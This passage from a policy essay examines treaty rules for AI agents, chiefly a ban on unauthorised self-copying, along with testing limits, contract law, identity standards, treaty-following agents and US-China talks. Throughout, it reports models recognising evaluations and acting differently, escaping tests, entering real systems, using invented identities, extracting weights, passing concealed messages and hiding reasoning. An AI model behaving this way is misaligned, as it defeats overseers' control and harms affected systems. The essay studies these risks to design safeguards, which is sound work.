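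The result changes if the company puts an AI agent in charge of scaling. Suppose an engineer authorises up to 100 copies on the company's own account, but a typing error in the settings lets the agent start 1,000. This would breach the clause as drafted, although the only harm is a large bill and the engineer can stop every copy with one command. Regulators would waste time on such reports. The clause needs another sentence limiting it to copies that run on someone else's computer or account without permission, or that the operator cannot promptly stop. Exceeding the authorised number would otherwise be an internal matter, though it might suggest that the company's controls were poor.

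Helper agents are a harder case. A coding agent with a large job may start 20 helpers, each using the same model, and combine their work. The Beijing wording would make this very common practice illegal without explicit human approval and assistance for every helper. The revised clause allows it, provided the helpers stay on approved machines and a person can stop them all.

Helpers can also start helpers. If each of the 20 starts 20 more, and each of those does the same, the original agent has 8,420 descendants. The authorised limit should therefore cover the original agent and all its descendants together, and no helper should have more permissions than the agent that started it. The stop command must also reach descendants when the helpers that started them have already finished. If a helper rents a server with the operator's credit card and starts a copy there to meet a deadline, that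 is a breach, because nobody approved the new account. Asking an airline's booking agent for a seat is not a breach, because the airline runs that agent under its own authorisation.

### Outcomes, capabilities and safeguards

The revised clause bans an outcome: an unauthorised copy of an agent running. Governments could instead ban agents that can copy themselves, or require safeguards that make copying difficult.

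| Form of rule | Applied to copying | What a test before release can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an outcome | No unauthorised copy may run | How the agent behaved in the test | Penalties come after the copying |
| Ban on a capability | Nobody may release an agent able to copy itself | That the agent has the ability, if it succeeds | Forbids many useful agents |
| Duty to keep safeguards | Operators must limit copies and be able to stop them | Whether the limit and the stop command work | An agent may find a way round them |

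A capability ban seems attractive because a regulator could enforce it before any harm occurs. Testers would put an agent in an isolated network with some money, a cloud account and a copy of its own model, then see whether it could set up a working duplicate. Success would prove that the agent can replicate itself, but failure might only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

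The larger problem is that copying an agent requires ordinary skills, such as renting a server, moving files and installing software. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that by 2025 models could already start cloud servers, write code that spreads itself and, where security was simple, extract their own weights. It described GPT-5 as well short of full replication because the model completed only half of software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, whereas replication might need weeks of work. That gap has since narrowed, as agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A capability ban strict enough to be effective would therefore soon prohibit many of the agents that companies use to run their computers. Capability bans make more sense for designing biological weapons, a skill with far fewer ordinary uses.

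Safeguards are the easiest to test before release. An inspector can order an agent to start a 21st helper when the limit is 20, and see whether the system blocks it. The inspector can also give the stop command while hundreds of helpers are running and time how long the last one takes to stop. But passing such tests shows only that the safeguards withstood the methods the inspector tried.

The best treaty would probably ban the outcome and give inspectors safeguards to enforce. It would use capability tests only to decide which agents need the strictest safeguards.

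### Behavioural tests as proof of compliance

A treaty should not accept behavioural tests as proof that an agent complies with the ban, although a developer might offer them and the results would be useful. Testers would give the agent an opportunity to copy itself without permission and a reason to do so, such as a warning that the operator is about to shut it down, and count how often it copied itself.

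If an agent never copies itself in *n* independent tests, the usual 95% upper limit on its true rate of copying is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that met similar situations a million times a day would make about 3,000 unauthorised copies daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean tests.

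Even three million tests would prove little if the agent behaved differently in real use. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that one model it had tested before release often considered that it might be under evaluation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises similar evidence that models are learning to distinguish tests from deployment. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a pass is weaker evidence than it looks. A model may also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during exercises they had been told were simulated, so a model that often expects a test may be less careful with real systems.

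Regulators should therefore treat a bad test result as a reason to delay release, and a good one as only part of the evidence needed to approve it. They should also require tests of the safeguards and samples of the agent's logs after release. The limit on helpers is outside the model, so it should work whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. Independent auditors should choose the tests, as AI Safety Connect recommends, because a developer that knows the tests in advance can train its model to pass them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong suggests that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere work out together what evidence to require before deployment, and how outsiders can check it without seeing the model's weights or trade secrets.

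### The case for short bans, and the objections

A short ban is easy to understand and hard to bargain away. If the rule is that no agent may copy itself onto a stranger's computer, a company cannot plead that the copy was useful or that its competitors do the same. A former researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views*, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Simple bans can also create a stigma that affects countries outside the treaty, as happened with landmines. Self-copying agents might acquire one, since people already know what a computer virus is. "Unduly" seeking power probably would not, because few people could say what counts as undue.

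The Global Call argues that red lines are feasible because they are the "lowest common denominator" among rival governments. The mix of Chinese and Western signatories partly supports this. But most signatories do not have to enforce anything, and the campaign has avoided the hardest disagreements by leaving definitions to later talks.

Vagueness is a serious objection to some red lines. A ban on seeking power, for example, might cover an agent that increases its resources by earning money for its owner. Negotiators can make such a line more precise, but another researcher in the same interviews said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it. The copying clause has this problem, since it would not cover an agent that gained dangerous influence without making any copies. That is a good reason to have other rules as well, but a treaty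 can ban one dangerous act without covering every danger. Negotiators should replace the line on power with specific acts, such as obtaining accounts or permissions that nobody granted, and drop whatever they cannot define.

Rapid technical change is less of a problem for bans on outcomes. A threshold based on today's models may be useless in two years, but an unauthorised copy on somebody else's server will still be easy to recognise in 2040. Lists of required safeguards will go out of date, so they belong in an annex that the parties can amend without a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol, for example, lets its parties tighten existing limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by a vote that binds them all.

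Bans can also restrict beneficial work. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that restrictions on harmful hacking may slow the development of agents that find security flaws before attackers do. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which the campaign cites as a success, shows how disagreement over a ban's scope can prevent a binding treaty. Governments widely agreed to prohibit cloning babies but disagreed about whether to prohibit cloning embryos for medical research. The planned treaty became a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

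Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, answered a similar objection in The Verge's report by saying that companies can comply by not building such systems until they know how to make them safe. That reply is reasonable for superintelligence but doesn't suit coding agents with helpers, which people already use safely every day. A rule based on permission would suit those agents better. A security company may attack a client's network because the client agreed, and a developer may study self-copying agents on its own isolated machines.

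The last objection is that AI systems have already crossed some of the lines. By Türk's standard, the models that escaped from tests in 2026 were too powerful, and according to the Shanghai statement, some systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. This makes a capability ban nearly unworkable, because governments would have to withdraw products that many companies depend on, and nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. A ban on outcomes could apply to future conduct from the first day, with perhaps a year for companies to install the required safeguards. Earlier violations would not make it pointless, just as existing stockpiles did not make it pointless to ban chemical weapons in 1993.

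## Rules for the software itself: contract law, identity standards and treaty-following agents

A ban on certain actions by AI agents is useful only if investigators can find out who is responsible for each agent. Contract law has dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because companies let computers place and accept orders long before AI agents existed. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), where governments draft common rules for cross-border business, has produced two texts that cover such software. The 2005 Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts is a treaty, while the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting is a template that becomes binding only when a national parliament enacts it.

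### Contracts that no person has reviewed

The 2005 convention applies to any "automated message system". The text on the Cyber Policy Portal defines this as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing each action or response. The definition depends on what the system does and sets no minimum level of intelligence, so it covers both a simple reordering program and an AI agent.

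Under article 12, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did. The article leaves open who is bound, but UNCITRAL's *Explanatory note on the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2006) attributes the system's messages to the person or company on whose behalf it operates. A computer cannot hold rights or owe obligations. UNCITRAL also rejected the comparison with a human sales agent, whose faulty behaviour can sometimes limit the employer's liability. Its staff anticipated AI that could learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, but only as a theoretical possibility.

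Under article 7 of the 2024 model law, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The agent normally orders 400 towels a year, but one day it orders 40,000, and the supplier's own agent accepts immediately. The model law covers deals between two machines (UN Information Service, 2024). Under article 7, the order counts as the hotel's, even though nobody there saw it.

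Article 8, which is optional, might protect the hotel. It stops the supplier from relying on the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hotel did not expect it. A supplier that has sold the hotel 400 towels every year should have known. If the agent had ordered 600, the hotel would probably have to pay. Under Article 10, if the towels came from a country under trade sanctions, the hotel could not escape a penalty merely because software had chosen them.

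A convention on agents could adopt articles 7 and 10 of the model law with few changes, but they would settle only whose agent took an action. If an agent entered a hospital's network and caused damage, other rules would determine whether the person it acted for had to pay. The model law also applies only to contracts and does not cover disputes between the user of a system and the company that provides it.

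### Why agreement was easier in commercial law

UNCITRAL lists 21 parties to the 2005 convention. The treaty needed only three ratifications but took more than seven years to enter into force. Russia is by far the largest economy among the parties. China signed in 2006 but has not ratified, and the United States has not signed.

Model laws have spread much further. UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which helped give electronic contracts the same standing as paper ones. China and parts of the United States have enacted it, according to a September overview by UNCITRAL (2026). Both countries accepted common rules that they could reword or later repeal. The convention has also been more influential as a template than as a treaty. By 2024, more than 30 states had enacted its main provisions, but it was in force in only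 18.

The September overview does not yet track the 2024 model law, so the law's uptake is hard to judge. The Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade offers a second route, since it also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the Commonwealth law aims to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

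Governments agreed on the 2024 model law quickly. They gave the subject to a working group in 2022 and adopted the text by consensus in July 2024. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in a resolution, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which passed without a vote.

The main reason is that both sides of a sale want the contract to be valid. A country that recognises contracts made by software helps its own exporters, whatever other countries do, and gives up no advantage to a rival. Joining the 2005 convention also imposes almost no burden. UNCITRAL points out that it requires no new national body and no reports, and businesses can exclude it from their contracts. States can also narrow its scope. Singapore excluded sales of land, and Russia applies the convention only when the parties to a contract have agreed to use it. The convention doesn't need inspectors, because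 a company that loses money on a broken contract has a strong incentive to sue.

Governments also left out most provisions that would have restricted anyone. The model law's drafters considered requiring operators to ensure that their systems obey the law, but settled for the weaker rule in article 10. They also considered requiring companies to disclose information about their systems, but left that to other laws. Where some countries wanted a provision and others thought it unnecessary or harmful, the drafters made it optional.

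These drafters avoided the kind of duty that would make up most of a convention on AI agents, so their consensus is weak evidence that governments would accept such a convention. It better supports the narrower conclusion that governments can agree that a person is always behind an automated act. No one appears to be working on extending that principle to accidents. The working group now deals only with contracts for supplying data, according to a June report by UNCITRAL (2026).

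### The ITU's work on identity

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for telephone networks and radio, announced a focus group on trustworthy AI agents at a summit in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the group will develop frameworks to keep agents identifiable, trustworthy and under "meaningful human control", particularly in payments and critical infrastructure. The ITU is worried about agents that impersonate people or take decisions nobody authorised. It has not defined "meaningful human control", a term that governments have debated for years in talks on autonomous weapons.

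The ITU usually gathers experts in a focus group before it begins work on a formal standard. This group brings together engineers, lawyers and policy specialists to seek consensus. The Next Web's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) reported that the group would meet first in Paris in November and again in Geneva in January, and that technical recommendations were the likely result. The ITU had published no standard when it launched the group, and one meeting is not enough to produce one.

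The ITU cannot enforce its standards, but governments can. A parliament can require every agent on sale in its country to meet a named standard, and World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base such technical regulations on relevant international standards. A ministry can have a similar effect without a new law by writing the standard into its purchasing contracts, because a company that sells to the government may find it cheaper to build one compliant product for all its customers. Courts can also use a well-known standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

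The ITU's X.509 standard is a good precedent for an identity standard for AI agents. First published in 1988, it sets the format of the digital certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. No treaty requires websites to use these certificates. Website owners use them mainly because browsers warn visitors away from sites without a valid one.

Certificates for agents could work in much the same way. A company would register with an approved issuer and receive a certificate containing its name, the agent's permissions and an expiry date. The agent would sign each request with a secret key, and the website receiving it would check the signature. If the agent misbehaved, the website's owner would know which company to contact, and the issuer could cancel the certificate.

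Identity certificates would mainly help with agents whose operators want to be identified. An agent that breaks in with a stolen password will not present a certificate. Websites could refuse agents without certificates, but an agent can pretend to be a person, as one of AISI's agents did using invented identities. The only complete solution would be to make people prove that they are human, which would take away much of their online privacy. Identity standards are therefore most useful for transactions such as payments, where banks already check who their customers are.

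China has already issued national standards on how agents identify themselves and interact. If other large markets write incompatible ones, a company might need several identity systems for the same agent. The ITU can therefore argue for common standards on commercial as well as safety grounds. The commercial argument also helped UNCITRAL.

### Whose agent it is, and which one

The law-journal article *How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties every action to a human principal, the person or company the agent acts for. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units, each with coherent goals of its own.

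The difference is clearest when one agent starts many others. Suppose a company's coding agent starts 400 helpers, and one of them deletes a customer's database. Thin identity links the helpers to the company, which is all the customer needs in order to sue. Thick identity is harder to establish, because it is unclear whether the 400 helpers count as one agent or 400, and whether an agent remains the same if the company replaces its underlying model. These questions matter if the law is meant to influence the agent directly, for example by taking away something it needs for its goals.

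The article proposes solving both problems with an "A-corp", a company that people own but AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The human owners would supply the thin identity. Thick identity would emerge gradually, because AI systems controlling an A-corp's money would have an incentive to share that control only with systems with the same goals. Each A-corp would then behave as a single agent and respond to the threat of losing money.

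This is an ingenious idea, but a treaty should not depend on it. Nobody knows whether AI systems would sort themselves in this way. An A-corp with little money could also leave a victim with nothing to collect, as shell companies can, unless the law required insurance or made the owners pay. Governments have so far taken the opposite position. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools without legal personality.

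Thin identity is enough for most of what a convention on agents would do, including compensation, fines and incident reports. Inspectors would also need a technical identifier for each running copy, so they could count the copies and check that a stop command had reached them all. A serial number would be enough, and nobody would have to decide whether two copies are the same agent in any deeper sense.

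### How a treaty-following agent would work

Identifying an agent helps investigators after something has gone wrong. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into the agent, so that it obeys its principal except where that would breach a designated treaty. The proposal adapts an earlier one by O'Keefe and others for agents that follow domestic law. It also resembles companies' existing practice of training models on a written "constitution" or specification, except that the document would be a treaty.

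The article is about agents that governments use in areas such as intelligence, military planning and logistics. Officials who receive an illegal order sometimes refuse it, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution. An agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to law would do none of these things. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. Foreign governments would also struggle to tell whether such an agent had broken a treaty on orders or on its own initiative, and might assume it was following orders. A government that meant to keep its promises would then have difficulty proving it.

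Suppose two rival governments sign a treaty with this clause: "No Party shall use an AI agent to enter a listed electricity network of another Party without that Party's permission." An intelligence officer tells an agent to get into the other country's grid and leave a hidden way back in, without switching anything off. Under the procedure in *Treaty-Following AI*, the agent would write out its reasoning before acting, roughly as follows:

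1. It notices that the target is a foreign electricity network and looks for treaty provisions that might apply.
2. It finds the clause and confirms that the network is on the list. The officer might argue that hidden access harms nobody, but the clause forbids entry whether or not any damage follows.
3. If the clause were unclear, the agent would consult other relevant international law and any rulings by the treaty's arbitrators, then rank the possible readings.
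4. It estimates how likely the act is to be a breach and compares the result with the "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty or its arbitrators could define. In this case a breach is almost certain.
5. It refuses, and might offer to search its own country's grid for the same weakness.

Reasoning like this before every action would be slow and expensive. The article suggests that agents could use quick judgement for ordinary tasks, reuse stored reasoning from similar cases, or ask a specialised legal agent. People likewise rarely consult a lawyer before acting.

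If a treaty's risk limit allowed any action with up to a 5% chance of being a breach, and a government's agents took 10,000 actions at that limit, they would commit about 500 breaches. Negotiators should therefore cap the total risk across all of a government's agents and set a much lower limit for irreversible actions.

### Who decides what the treaty means

The article offers two ways to interpret the treaty. Agents could apply the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or the parties could write their own rules and create a court or arbitral body to settle doubts. In either case the agent makes the first decision, usually within seconds and without a lawyer. The second approach seems better for a treaty between rivals because a shared court or arbitral body could correct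 both sides' agents.

Models have shown some skill at this work. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading student contest in international law. The judges gave the arguments average to superior marks, with a few near-perfect scores. They praised the organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker.

Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a more worrying fault when they asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. The models gave plausible answers and could describe the correct method for identifying a rule. Further questioning showed that they had not used that method and had relied on unsuitable sources such as reports by nonprofits. Newer models probably make fewer legal mistakes, but a better answer does not prove that the model used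 the method it described.

Other governments would need a reason to trust the design. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that each party publish the hidden instructions its agents receive, along with the treaty text they must follow. The parties could then stress-test the agents until all of them accepted how the agents interpreted the treaty. According to the article, an agent doesn't have to reason as a human lawyer would, as long as its decisions are predictable and acceptable to the parties. The article compares this with how people assess judges, which is partly by their consistency from case to case, since nobody can read their minds. It also gives the main counterargument, that a judge probably shares the concepts of the people who wrote the law, while an AI system may not.

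### Four ways it could fail

Vague treaty language is the most familiar problem. Governments often choose vague words because they disagree, as they did when they settled on "control and human judgment" for autonomous weapons. The words then have no agreed meaning for an agent to find. Norway's agents and Turkey's might read them quite differently, and both readings could be defensible. The article's main answer is the arbitral body, which would help once it had decided a few cases. Negotiators could also test the text before signing by giving both sides' agents the same thousand imaginary situations. Where the answers differed, the text would need more work, if the negotiators wanted to resolve the disagreement at all.

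Biased interpretation is harder to detect. Developers train models partly on people's approval, which can teach a model to favour what its user wants to hear. A treaty-following agent might then stretch the treaty's wording, or assume unlikely facts, to permit what its government wants to do. A government or developer could also introduce the bias deliberately. Publishing the agent's instructions would expose crude attempts to do this, but not a bias acquired in training. The parties' stress tests would be more useful if they repeated each case with the countries' roles swapped. An agent that lets its own government enter a rival's network but calls the reverse a breach is obviously biased, whatever reasons it gives.

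The most serious objection is that a government could remove the constraint. A government that promises to use treaty-following agents also controls the computers they run on, so it could retrain the model, change its instructions, or give the forbidden task to another agent. The article recognises part of this problem. It considers covering all of a state's agents so that one department cannot pass a task to another, and concedes that parties would have to verify that deployed agents still had the agreed instructions. That verification would require some of the inspections the proposal is meant to reduce. A digital fingerprint of the approved model could show that a declared data centre was running it, but could not rule out a secret data centre.

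The proposal therefore works better against disobedient officials than against a government determined to cheat. An intelligence officer could not quietly order an approved agent into a foreign grid. Someone would have to ask engineers to disable the constraint, which takes time, leaves records and adds potential whistleblowers. This is useful because many governments want their staff to respect treaties, but the proposal still falls well short of the "self-executing" commitment hoped for in *Treaty-Following AI*.

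Even if a government is honest, its agent might not be reliable. The article acknowledges that models may behave well when they recognise a test, that attackers can hijack agents with hidden instructions, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions can teach it to hide them. Two agents might also pass each other concealed messages about loopholes.

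The article replies that written reasoning can still help people predict when an agent will change its mind, even if it does not faithfully describe the model's internal process. It also calls on developers and governments to preserve reasoning that people can monitor. But it accepts that the proposal depends on further research into more durable controls, and it does not recommend directly using today's systems in this way. Governments should not wait for perfect obedience from agents, since their human staff break treaties too. But they should add a second barrier outside the agent, such as a monitor that can block its actions, so that an attacker would have to overcome both the agent's own obedience and the barrier.

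A convention on civilian agents would need to extend treaty-following to companies, which *Treaty-Following AI* leaves for later work. National laws could require companies to build agents that follow certain clauses of the convention. The article also suggests that middle powers could allow only agents that meet agreed standards into their markets. This approach would work best with a simple rule, because an agent needs much less legal skill to check whether a system's owner has given permission than to judge whether a wartime attack is proportionate.

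A treaty-following agent would still need to get the facts right. If it believed it was in a simulation, as Anthropic's models did, it might find no breach and carry on. The law should therefore require an agent to treat any system outside its approved test environment as real, and to stop and ask a person when it cannot tell.

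## The United States, China and the search for a global agreement

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so a convention on agents would achieve much less if either government stayed out. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they signed nothing on AI in May. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May meeting and concluded that both claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it. Washington presented the outcome as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. It is therefore also important to identify which government put each part of the later understandings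 in writing.

### What the two governments wrote down in September

After the Washington summit, each government published its own statement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. China's Foreign Ministry added that the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communications.

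The American version, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a round held just before the summit as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

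Officials' remarks were more modest than the fact sheet. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. These remarks are compatible with the fact sheet, because the dialogue and the channel are only arrangements for talking, and neither government accepted a limit on any AI system.

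Neither statement is likely to be legally binding. A document can be a treaty without being called one. In 1994, the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement. But in September each government described the outcome in its own words, and states normally use memorandums of understanding when they want to avoid legal obligations. If China ignored a call on the new channel, the United States could object politically but would have no legal claim.

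The channel could still be useful. Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company, enters the network of a Chinese port and starts changing container records. Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably treat it as an attack. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion, which accounts the agent was using and when the company had stopped it. But Washington would have reasons to keep quiet, since a warning would expose an American company's failure and Beijing might not believe the explanation.

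Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", whose history suggests how to fill this gap. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 but did not agree until 1971 on when to notify each other of nuclear accidents. The 1971 agreement requires each party to inform the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. An equivalent for AI agents could require a government to call within a few hours of learning that an agent from its territory has entered the other country's infrastructure, or that the agent's operator cannot stop it.

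Crisis communication also requires each government to take the other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What officials said after Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, records an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The two reported understandings on AI are more specific but have weaker sources.

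The first concerns military AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. His first statement covers every military decision, while the second would let a drone choose its own target if the strike was not "major". Even the first might allow the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars by itself, because a person is involved in launching it.

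*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden reached a narrower but better documented understanding that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments included in their official accounts. Bessent's remarks are useful evidence of what American officials think the two leaders accept, but much weaker evidence of what China would accept in writing.

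The second understanding is an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The evidence for it is a report by a minor financial news site, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also says Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without discussing its definition. Even if the report is right, the two countries only intend to agree on guardrails later.

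In public the leaders sounded further apart. Trump said at the Shenzhen meetings that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He warned that rules might slow innovation, whereas Xi wanted people to keep control of the technology (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Trump's position is less contradictory than it looks, because he objects to international rules for American companies, and a private understanding with the one government he regards as a serious rival doesn't create any.

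Such an understanding depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, but a treaty would also bind his successor, at least until the United States withdrew from it.

The two governments also continued to compete that week. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the understanding on military AI was unrelated to that competition. He also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. That makes it hard to see what limit on development his government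 would accept.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised four layers of checks on their most capable models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

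1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The promise most relevant to agents, in the first layer, is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is close to the ban on unauthorised entry that a convention would contain. It covers training as well as products on sale, so it applies to the kind of test in which most of the 2026 breaches happened.

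The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes differing reactions to the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

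American law might give the accord slightly more force than Trump's phrase suggests. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when companies broke their own published privacy policies. A company that advertised independent audits but never held any could face a similar case. But the commission would decide whether to bring it, and a foreign hospital damaged by an agent could not bring it itself.

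A moral obligation also binds people more firmly than it binds companies. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia but had resigned as its chief executive by the Shenzhen summit. Nvidia may well keep his promise, but a statute would apply to the company whoever ran it. The accord acknowledges that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, and Congress could turn the four layers into law with little redrafting.

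Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a signatory that ignored it would face criticism at most.

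The promise to share alerts may matter more than the rest of the Paris Call. A few governments and companies can start exchanging warnings immediately, and each warning helps its recipient even if nobody else joins. The promise of outside testing "where appropriate" adds little, because each signatory decides when testing is appropriate.

### The United Nations, the G20 and the Manchester Compact

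In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI, with 40 experts, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every UN member can take part in the dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that the panel released a preliminary report at the meeting, with evidence of human-rights violations and growing harm to women and children. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced several initiatives there, including a child-safety pledge and a global fund for AI.

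Neither body can make rules or punish anyone, but both could help governments reach a treaty by giving them a shared account of the danger. The UN's scientific panel on climate change published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention in 1992. The convention turned out to be weak, but its negotiators did not have to settle the science among themselves.

On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. His request does not bind any state to the deadline. He is about to leave office after ten years, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading. Hickok and colleagues, of the campaign group CAIDP, argue that the choice of successor is therefore critical for AI governance.

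The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two obstacles to the UN's ambitions. The United States and China are rivals, and private companies, which compete with one another just as fiercely, hold most of the capability. China has meanwhile been building its own group of partners, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

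The G20 is smaller than the UN and includes both the United States and China. Its ministers issued a statement on 2 September 2026 that emphasised national sovereignty. G20 statements are not binding, and an emphasis on sovereignty makes common rules harder to agree on, because each government can treat its AI policy as its own affair.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, argued in September that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China let it act as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The claim has some support, since Britain persuaded both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, though the declaration was not binding.

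Burnham set out four guardrails on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. The fourth is that the public can be confident AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

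Some of these guardrails would be more useful in a treaty than others. Governments can write incident reporting and independent checks into law, and inspectors can enforce them. No developer can guarantee that an agent will always do what people want, so a guardrail requiring this would have to become a duty to monitor agents and be able to stop them. The last guardrail expresses a hope, so negotiators should leave it in the preamble.

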